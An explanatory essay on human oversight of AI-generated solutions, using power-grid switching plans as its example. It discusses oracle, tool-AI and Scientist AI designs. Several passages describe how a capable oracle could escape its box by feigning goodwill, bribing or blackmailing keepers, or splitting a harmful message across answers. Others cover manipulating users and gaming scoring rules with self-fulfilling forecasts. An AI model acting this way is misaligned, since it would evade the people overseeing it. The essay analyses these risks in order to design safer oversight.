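# Human oversight of AI solutions that operators cannot understand, evaluate or modify

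## The problem of approving a solution one cannot check

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can refuse, correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, among other laws, requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk, and adds that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the means to carry it out. That condition is hard to meet when an AI system produces a complete solution, meaning a finished plan, proof, diagnosis or program that a person must accept or reject as a whole. The operator, the person who uses the output and answers for what happens next, may be unable to follow, test or change it. How much control operators have when they can only approve or reject a solution is an open question.

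Electricity grids are one example. Each high-voltage line in a transmission grid has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating. When a line nears its limit, operators can pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive, or re-route the power almost for free by switching connections inside substations. Suppose a wind front arrives early and a line overloads. An AI system proposes a dozen switching actions at nine substations, in a fixed order, with two changes of generator output in between. The operator has six minutes to accept or refuse the plan.

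The plan is invented, but the setting is realistic. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, built a similar assistant for a simulated grid. They write that operators of a real grid may have several hours to put a remedy in place, or only a few minutes after an unexpected fluctuation. Their assistant needs less than a second. Their test grid has 118 substations and 186 lines, with at most 2^532 possible configurations, a number with 161 digits. There are 72,958 single switching actions, and so more than five billion ways to take two in a row. No operator will search that many options by hand. This assistant gives its user more help than the invented one, because it shows a ranked list of candidates and lets the operator try each in a load-flow simulation, which calculates how much power every line would carry.

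### Understanding, evaluating and modifying

The operator in this story may lack any of three abilities, and can lack one while having the others. Understanding the solution means knowing how it works, including why it involves these substations and why in this order. Evaluating it means telling whether it is good, which here means that it clears the overload, causes no new one and costs no more than it should. Modifying it means changing one part without breaking the rest, perhaps because a repair crew is working on one of the lines.

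An operator can evaluate and modify a plan without understanding it. With a good simulator, the operator can run the plan, check that every line stays under its limit, and confirm that a variant avoiding the repair crew's line also passes. None of this requires knowing why the search picked those nine substations. The simulator in Dorfer and colleagues' test environment works from forecasts of load, generation and weather, so its accuracy varies, and a pass shows that a plan is safe enough but not that it is the best one available. Even with these limits, the operator learns something real about the plan from these tests.

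The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is a fair example of human operators choosing measures that they understood individually but whose combined effect they could not assess in the time they had. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that power began to swing back and forth across the grid about half an hour before the collapse. The operators used well-known remedies: they reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines, cut exports to France and switched off some reactors, devices that hold voltage down. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports the expert panel's finding that such measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. High voltage then knocked generators off the grid, each loss pushed the voltage up further, and the Iberian system collapsed less than a minute and a half after the first plant tripped. Bialek notes that the rise in voltage was not surprising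 in itself, and attributes the blackout directly to people overlooking how the oscillations and the voltage would interact. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists many other factors, including weak voltage control and uneven practices between regions, so the switching should not get all the blame.

Operators who can understand and evaluate a solution may still be unable to modify it. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) works through a toy grid with five connection points. Moving the grid from its current state to the cheapest one requires changing the generators' outputs and the layout of one substation. Changing the outputs first overloads one line to 112% of its thermal rating, and changing the substation first overloads a different line to 105%. The operator can avoid both overloads by moving the generators to an intermediate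 setting that both layouts can tolerate, switching the substation, and then moving the generators to their final setting.

An operator could follow all three steps, confirm each in simulation, and still ruin the plan by deleting the odd-looking detour at the start. The simulator will show that the edit fails, but it will not supply one that works. In a three-step plan, a person can probably find the reason for the detour and edit around it, but a plan with a dozen steps may have few safe edits, and the screen does not mark them. Morsy and colleagues add that sometimes no single intermediate setting exists, and the route has to pass through other layouts outside the goal.

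### What counts as control

This problem came up early in arms-control debates. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for delegates to those talks, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

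The second premise describes the grid operator's predicament with a weapon in place of a substation. Roff and Moyes named four things that human control depends on:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and a chance to intervene in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

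Armed forces have often required only that an operator be "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes this requirement as too loose, because the operator usually has little knowledge, little time and a tendency to go along with what the system offers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays reports, from Human Rights Watch among others, of officers who approved targeting outputs after as little as twenty seconds, spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic. This evidence about a wartime practice is second-hand and gives no error rate, but it shows how small the human role can become while a human formally remains in the process.

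*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory of free will and moral responsibility to set two necessary conditions for human control to be meaningful. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates them. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not humidity. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects be traceable to at least one person who helps design or use it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it.

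Suppose the grid operator has a reason to want a different plan, such as keeping a hospital on two separate supply lines. The system tracks that reason if the plan would have changed because of it. An operator who can only accept or refuse the plan can block it for that reason but cannot change it. The tracing condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the person who understands the system may be a designer. A grid company could argue that it is enough for the engineers who built and tested the planner to understand it, and for the operator to understand only their own part. Nobody has settled whether that argument is good enough. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* calls the concept relatively vague and contested in law.

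Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish three human capabilities in delegating work to AI, which help describe what the operator can still do. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation involving the system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. They concede that pulling the plug could also be called an instruction, but it is a special one because it overrides all keyboard input.

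These capabilities concern the AI system, whereas understanding, evaluating and modifying concern one particular solution. An engineer may know exactly how the planner's search algorithm works and still be unable to say why tonight's plan opens a given breaker. An operator who can only accept or refuse has a little control in Critch and Krueger's sense, but not much comprehension, and can instruct the system only by asking again. This control is weaker than the ability to unplug a misbehaving machine, because unplugging usually ends the problem, while refusing the plan leaves the line overloaded and little time to fix it. The value of being able to refuse therefore depends largely on what the operator can do next without the AI.

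### Levels of automation and automation bias

Engineers often describe the division of work between person and computer as a level of automation. The aviation safety site SKYbrary reproduces a widely used scale. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At levels 2 and 3 it suggests many ways of doing the task, or puts them in order of priority. At level 4 it recommends one way, at level 5 it carries out that recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. Above that it acts first and informs people afterwards. The dozen-step plan with an "accept" button is at level 5.

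The scale records who chooses and who initiates the action, but not how much the approver understands. Level 5 covers both an engineer who has traced every step and one who approved after a glance. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes this complaint about AI coding agents, several of which ask a person to approve commands whose consequences the person cannot realistically assess in the time available. If a rule requires only approval, someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it. Lumbroso does not object to the approval step itself, since a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

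People also tend to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Explanations do not reliably help. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

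Automation bias varies with circumstances. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of the bias. But more diligence helps only where people are able to check, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a situation in which they may not be able to. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more dimensions and applies its criteria more precisely, and then asks a person to watch whether it decides well. The person cannot follow the decisions in real time, so they can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the job in the first place, it is unclear what that verdict rests on. Bainbridge called this monitoring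 "an impossible task".

### What an approval adds

Bodkin and colleagues take the strongest position, writing that approval of AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless". Some arithmetic gives a more exact answer. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad, and a reviewer accepts or refuses each. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Reviewer | Bad plans refused | Good plans refused | Plans accepted | Bad plans among them |
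| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) |
| Refuses 60% of bad plans, 10% of good ones | 30 | 95 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| Cannot tell them apart, refuses 20% of each | 10 | 190 | 800 | 40 (5.0%) |
| Refuses 10% of bad plans, 20% of good ones | 5 | 190 | 805 | 45 (5.6%) |

The reviewer who catches 60% of the bad plans cuts the share of accepted plans that are bad by more than half. The reviewer who cannot tell good plans from bad ones rejects 190 good plans, and an accepted plan is as likely to be bad as if nobody had reviewed it. The number of bad plans that go ahead falls from 50 to 40, but only because fewer plans go ahead overall. The last reviewer does harm, and could be someone who rejects whatever looks unfamiliar in a setting where the good plans are the unfamiliar ones.

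The odds that a plan is bad before review are 50 to 950 here. The odds that an approved plan is bad are those odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the fraction of bad plans the reviewer approves divided by the fraction of good plans the reviewer approves. This ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 0.44, for the competent reviewer, and 1 for anyone who refuses good and bad plans at the same rate, whatever the rate.

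So approval adds something when reviewers are more likely to refuse bad plans than good ones. Understanding the plan is one way to achieve this, and the operator's simulator is another. "Meaningless" therefore seems too strong as a general claim, though it fits well enough where a reviewer can neither understand the plan nor test it independently.

In the table, the reviewer who cannot tell good plans from bad refused 200 plans, while the competent reviewer refused 125. A company that counted refusals as evidence of vigilance would rate the less competent reviewer higher. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements whose reviewers lack the practical capacity for independent judgment, and recommends explicit tests of a reviewer's ability to review. A company could test this directly by mixing in plans it knows to be bad and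 counting how many the reviewer catches. Bainbridge gives a reason for doing this in training rather than in live operation: artificially raising the computer's failure rate makes operators stop trusting the system.

### Three restrictions inside the question-only proposal

One proposal for keeping people in charge is that an AI system should only answer questions that people put to it. Writers on AI safety call a highly capable system of this kind an oracle. The idea sounds like a single rule, but people who discuss it often have different restrictions in mind:

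- A restriction on initiative: the AI proposes nothing unasked. The grid assistant of Dorfer and colleagues breaks this one, because it watches the grid continuously and starts searching for remedies when the state becomes unsafe.
- A restriction on action: the AI outputs answers and does nothing else. The same assistant comes close to meeting this one, since nothing reaches the grid until the operator confirms it.
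- A restriction on the size of the answer: each answer is small enough for the operator to check with the time and tools at hand.

Systems can satisfy these conditions in almost any combination. An alarm that warns that an overload is twelve minutes away is small and has no effect on the grid, but it gives the warning without being asked. A voice-controlled switch acts, but only when commanded.

Limiting the AI's initiative and action, but not the size of its solutions, does not help the operator who has six minutes to decide. Suppose the AI stays silent until the operator types, "What should I do about this overload?" It then prints the dozen-step plan and carries out none of it. The AI has taken no initiative and no action, but the operator still has only a few minutes to approve or reject a complete solution they cannot follow or change. For an AI that only answers questions to preserve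 human judgment, its solutions must also be limited in size, or the operator must have some other way to check them.

Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where this is not the most efficient way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a looser limit. It does not require people to review every action, as long as automated checks and limited permissions keep consequential activity "within assessable limits". How hard a solution is to assess has little to do with its length. For example, an operator without a simulator may have no way of judging the instruction "Open line 14".

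Morsy and colleagues build a limit of this kind into their planner. Each step is either a switching action or a change of generator output, never both, so that the operator can confirm one move before the next. This keeps every answer small. But in their five-point example, the only reason for the first move is the second, so an operator who saw the moves one at a time would have no grounds for preferring the detour to the direct route. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes a similar problem with existing control-room software, which works with snapshots and leaves the operator to figure out the long-term consequences of a series of actions. Small answers could easily create the same problem, because someone still has to combine them into a plan.

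*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a grid company's control room that presents a range of options with evidence for and against them, whereas other tools offer one recommendation to accept or reject. The operator still receives whole options but can compare them.

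## Arguments for and against an AI that only answers questions

An oracle is a highly capable AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines oracles at length. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, credits the name to Bostrom. An oracle looks safer than a system that acts, because a person stands between each answer and its effects. An AI that controls a power grid can cause a blackout before anyone notices a mistake. An oracle's mistaken recommendation has no effect until someone carries it out, and that person can think it over, ask a colleague or ignore it.

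The difficulty is that people build an oracle so that they can act on its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways to control such a system and found the results discouraging. One was physical confinement, which AI safety writers call boxing. But even a perfect box has to let the answers out, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists what a capable system might do with them: feign goodwill, bribe or blackmail its keepers, or give advice that leads indirectly to its release. The 2012 paper also covered ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, the psychological weaknesses of the people around it, and attempts to program a system so that its only aim is to answer. It found none of these sufficient, and concluded cautiously that an oracle is probably safer than an AI free to act.

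Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, who played its supervisor, to let it out. The person playing the oracle won surprisingly often. The games are weak evidence about machines, but they count against the idea that a supervisor can simply refuse to release one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had a more basic worry that picking the correct answer out of an enormous number of possible ones is already a search towards a goal. More computing power and data help with that search, so he argued that a capable enough oracle would tend to acquire both, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

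### Tool AI and the pressure to act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the trapped oracle was the wrong starting point. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, he criticised the institute for assuming that advanced AI would pursue goals of its own (Karnofsky, 2012). His model was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one (reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*). A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program has no overall goal that misleading the driver would serve.

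In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation. Some critics objected that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend, with reasons, that people collect more.

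In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that tools of this kind will lose out to agents for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic argument applies Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. When a planner answers the grid operator in under a second and the operator takes six minutes to decide, the operator accounts for more than 99% of the delay.

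Speed would matter less if people reliably improved the result, but Gwern doubts that they will keep doing so. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern says that by about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

The technical argument is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem. It can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has had enough training to learn when not to act. The argument is also only about ability, so it does not address Karnofsky's claim about safety.

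*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could end up acting as an agent. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best plan that uses only the resources at hand. A capable AI is itself one of those resources, possibly the most useful, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge of the work.

Karnofsky (2016) later wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about AI risk, but no longer held that view. A longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, may make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning makes it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. Karnofsky still saw potential in tools, but a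 greater risk than before that they would prove infeasible. The opacity of deep learning matters most to an operator, because a tool was supposed to show its reasoning.

The market has since moved towards agents. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* covers 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025, and companies had released or substantially upgraded 24 of them in the previous two years. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has extended its Dots assistants to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI now looks wrong, although the commercial success of agents has little bearing on whether a tool would be safer.

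### Answers that change what they describe

Gwern points out that even Google Maps, which only answers questions, changes traffic because so many drivers follow its routes. People in many cities, especially Los Angeles, accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a bank run. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the depositors read the newspaper. In a simplified version, the chance of a run is 0.1 if the published forecast is below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore both be accurate once published. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point, because it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication.

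Rewarding accuracy does not help the AI choose the better of the two. Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report has the best expected score as long as the report cannot affect the outcome. One such rule, squared error, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a run counted as 1 and no run as 0. The average penalty is 0.09 whether the AI announces 0.1 or 0.9, so the score is the same whether the bank probably survives or probably fails.

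If depositors were a little more nervous, so that a high forecast made a run 95% likely, the average penalty for announcing 0.95 would be 0.0475. The best-scoring forecast would then be the one that makes a run likely, because a run with a 95% chance of happening is easier to predict than the absence of a run with a 90% chance.

Oesterheld and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve that has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast on this curve is 1, meaning a certain run. Announcing it makes a run 94.6% likely, so the forecast is both harmful and slightly false. They prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. In their simulations of a toy setting, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10%. An AI could make such forecasts with no goal except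 a good score.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes removing this incentive by making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. Armstrong and O'Rourke had earlier proposed two designs to remove it, one that hides some answers and one that restricts what the answers can be.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle maximises its reward, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest reward of all. An ordinary oracle would give that answer every time. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

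1. The operator asks for the value of something measurable, F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the true value of F is known, scores the answer against it and gives the oracle its reward.
4. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

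The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². More generally, any strictly convex differentiable function g gives a suitable rule, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term F² that the answer cannot affect.

The safety argument is that the oracle gains no reward by manipulating people but still has a reason to be accurate. An answer can persuade people to release the oracle only if someone reads it, and whenever someone reads it, the reward is already fixed at zero. After an erasure, nobody reads the answer, so it cannot influence F. The oracle's best answer is therefore E(F | erasure), the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

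The proof requires that the box have no other leaks, that the oracle be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring, and that the question be precise enough for a machine to score. It also requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. An operator whose answer is erased must therefore manage without one, which is a problem during an overload on the grid. The oracle also learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions.

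Even when all these conditions hold, the answer predicts what would happen if nobody saw it, so it may be wrong once someone reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. If a forecast was published, the company instead earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For example, a company that would earn 25 if the forecast stayed hidden would earn 32.5 if a forecast of 25 were published.

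In the bank run example, a counterfactual oracle could still make a run more likely. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.55 if the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle reports 0.55, the newspaper prints it, and the chance rises to 0.9, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause a run. If the starting chance had been 0.45, printing the forecast would have lowered it to 0.1. The design removes the incentive to manipulate, but the answer's effect still depends on luck, or on an editor who considers what publishing it will do.

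*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to use its answers to prevent the outcomes it predicts. It proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so real users would still receive every answer.

Some questions do not fit the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the scoring system gets the result. Complete plans are even harder to score, because an automatic system would have to carry out or simulate a plan that nobody has read. Carrying it out would let the answer affect the world, which the erasure was meant to prevent. Simulating it requires a good simulator, and an operator who has one can test the plan directly.

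### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what it can be. The operators draw up a list, L, of answers they are confident are safe. The oracle picks one, people act on it, and the oracle receives its reward once the outcome is known. In the simplest version the list contains only "yes" and "no". If the question is which of several shares will do best over the next week, a possible reward is

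R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of shares on the list and r(o) is evidently the rank of the chosen one at the end of the week. With five shares, picking the best earns 1, the third-best earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0.

This design relies on the list for safety. If no answer on it leads to the oracle's release, the oracle cannot give one that does, however capable it is. The oracle must also be rewarded for each answer separately, because one that maximised its total reward over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that were dangerous in combination.

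Splitting a question between two oracles can defeat a limit on the length of each answer. Suppose people consider a five-bit answer safe, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is fine if they can check the first half before they ask for the second, but otherwise each oracle could supply half of a harmful message.

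Since people always see the answer, this design does not stop an answer from making itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers do not depend on anyone knowing them, or questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle stayed silent is still the best once it has spoken. In symbols, with ∅ for a blank answer, the condition is

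arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′))

where both sides range over the answers o′ in L.

The bank run example can fail this test even with a one-bit answer, which leaves little room for a hidden message but can still start a panic. Suppose the newspaper asks "Will there be a run?" and a "yes" frightens depositors as much as a high forecast did. Either answer is then right 90% of the time. With the more nervous depositors, "yes" is right 95% of the time, so it earns a higher reward than "no", even if a run would have been unlikely without it.

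The design does work for some questions that have no objective answer. For example, a funder who wants to know which of several research projects is most promising could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better the funder thinks its choice turned out. That judgment can be entirely subjective.

A complete plan is too long for a five-bit answer. Dorfer and colleagues' test grid has 72,958 possible switching actions, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. A sequence of twelve takes about 194 bits, or 39 five-bit answers. People could instead write 32 plans in advance and have the oracle choose one with a single five-bit answer. An operator who had studied all 32 would be well placed to evaluate the choice, but the oracle could never suggest a plan that nobody had thought of.

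### Whether asking the question keeps the operator in control

Scientist AI, a later design for a question-answering predictor, also aims to remove the concern about manipulation. Even without that concern, the grid operator who has six minutes left and asks for the cheapest way to clear the overload still gets the dozen-step plan.

The operator has decided the subject, the timing and the criterion (cost), all of which matter. If each answer takes about a second, the operator also has time to request a version that avoids the repair crew's line, and another that keeps the hospital on two supplies. The plan then changes in response to the operator's reasons, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires. This is much better than a plan with only an "accept" button. If the planner is reliable, the operator has control over every requirement they think to state.

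An operator's question only partly determines the plan an AI gives in answer. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, points out that a program cannot examine every possible plan, so the one it returns depends on the shortcuts in its search as well as on the goal. Two planners could answer the same question with different plans, and the operator could not tell from the question which was better.

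Yudkowsky also doubts that the explanation step is as easy as Karnofsky made it sound. If someone asks a chess computer why it moved a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but the evaluation would then depend on the laboratory, which could test a protein that nobody had asked about just as well.

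Yudkowsky argues that the obvious remedy, requiring plans that the user can understand, creates new problems because someone has to define understanding precisely enough for a program to aim at it. If the program aims only to give the user accurate beliefs, it might give a patient a true but hopeless prognosis regardless of the harm. If it aims only at good results, it might say something false that leads the patient to act well. Programmers could presumably combine the two aims, but they would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much benefit. These thought experiments don't show how often a real system would fail in these ways.

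The operator may not be the one who frames the question. In the low-bandwidth design, whoever sets up the system chooses the list of answers and the reward formula, which together define the question. If a grid company's planner measures cost by payments to power stations, the company has decided for every later operator that wear on the switches does not count. The oracle's answers might also influence what people ask next. Gwern, summarising Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warns that they might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions.

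The hardest problem for the question-only proposal is that operators do not always know what to ask. Gwern cites Armstrong's point that the summary of a suggestion might leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present the suggestion in the most attractive light. Operators could ask about the drawback only if they already suspected it. In Spain in April 2025, grid operators' remedies damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. If they had asked an oracle how to damp the oscillations, it could have correctly listed the same remedies without mentioning the voltage. An AI allowed to speak first could have warned them, but a strict ban on initiative rules out unrequested warnings.

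It is probably worth asking the AI the same question about every plan, such as "What would I object to in this plan if I knew about it?" But a useful answer requires the AI to know what the operator cares about, including things the operator has never put into words. LessWrong's page describes a system that can answer "what ought we to do?" as an advisor, and says that building a safe one is as hard as giving an AI human values in full. That may be too pessimistic for a power grid, where engineers can write down most of what matters, but it is more plausible for economic policy. Gwern adds that the more people trust a tool, the less they check it, so the question could easily become a formality.

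A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* made a similar objection in 2012. A program that only gives driving directions is probably safe, but if it gives large, complicated plans that people follow without understanding why, they could carry out a scheme they would never have agreed to. The commenter added that most of the benefit of a very capable AI would come from such plans. If so, limiting an oracle to answers that people can easily evaluate would give up much of the reason for building one.

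The usual reply is to break a large question into smaller ones that people can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle split into parts, so that people can check each part separately before asking the next question. Later researchers have tried having AI systems debate each other to find the part of an answer most worth checking. Splitting a plan into steps does not always work. In Morsy and colleagues' example, the detour at the start makes sense only once the later steps are known.

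Splitting the plan into claims about its effects often works better. For the dozen-step plan, the operator could ask whether each of the test grid's 186 lines stays under its limit after each step. That makes 2,232 questions, each with a definite answer. A person working by hand would have to answer about six every second to finish in six minutes, but a load-flow simulator can handle them easily.

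Someone still has to decide which claims to check. All 2,232 answers could be correct and the plan could still push the voltage too high, because the questions were all about overheating. An experienced engineer would also ask about voltage, and after the Iberian blackout probably everyone would. Engineers can build up a list of such questions over years for a system they know well, but they have less experience to draw on when the oracle proposes something nobody has tried.

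## Scientist AI, a question-answering predictor with a mathematical safety case

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It is the most developed current version of the question-only proposal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The user of a Scientist AI supplies a candidate answer along with the question, whereas an oracle may answer with a plan of its own.

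*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. For the overloaded power line, X would describe the state of the grid and the dozen proposed switching actions. Y might be "every line stays below its thermal limit for the next hour", and the system would return a probability such as 0.97. An operator who cannot follow the plan could use this probability as a second opinion on it. The plan itself has to come from somewhere else, such as the operator or another AI.

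The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that fit the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to calculate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues compare this division to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large neural network. The network can train on as many games as the rules can generate. The researchers hope to train the inference machine in the same way, on cases generated by the world model, so that its accuracy is limited more by computing power than by the supply of data.

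Proponents of Scientist AI argue that an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have almost no ability to act, since its only output is a probability. Its training method is meant to keep it from acquiring goals, and it keeps no memory between questions.

### How the 2026 design works

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the design into three stages.

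The first stage rewrites the training text to separate established facts from records of who said what. Measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time. A voltage reading in a grid company's log would be a fact. If an engineer wrote "voltage control is fine" in a shift report, the dataset would record only that the engineer wrote it. The system would have to estimate the probability that voltage control really was fine.

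Ordinary language models learn to continue text as people would, including when people flatter, bargain and lie. Under the new scheme, the model treats text as evidence to explain. If many authors report that a compound has some property, the simplest explanation is often that the compound has it. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but give no finished method, and it will sometimes be hard to decide whether a statement should count as a fact or a report. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but by the paper's rule, a published study with that finding would enter the dataset as a record of what its authors reported.

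In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor, or Q, learns to assign probabilities. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that would result from starting with a prior, P₀, over all the possible explanations and updating it correctly on the dataset, Dₙ:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here x is the context and y is the statement in question.

The Predictor can answer directly, but a quick answer to a hard question may be poor. A second model, the Explainer, therefore proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question. The Predictor judges how likely each of them is, and the system averages over the possibilities using the law of total probability:

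P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where z runs over the ways the intermediate statements could turn out.

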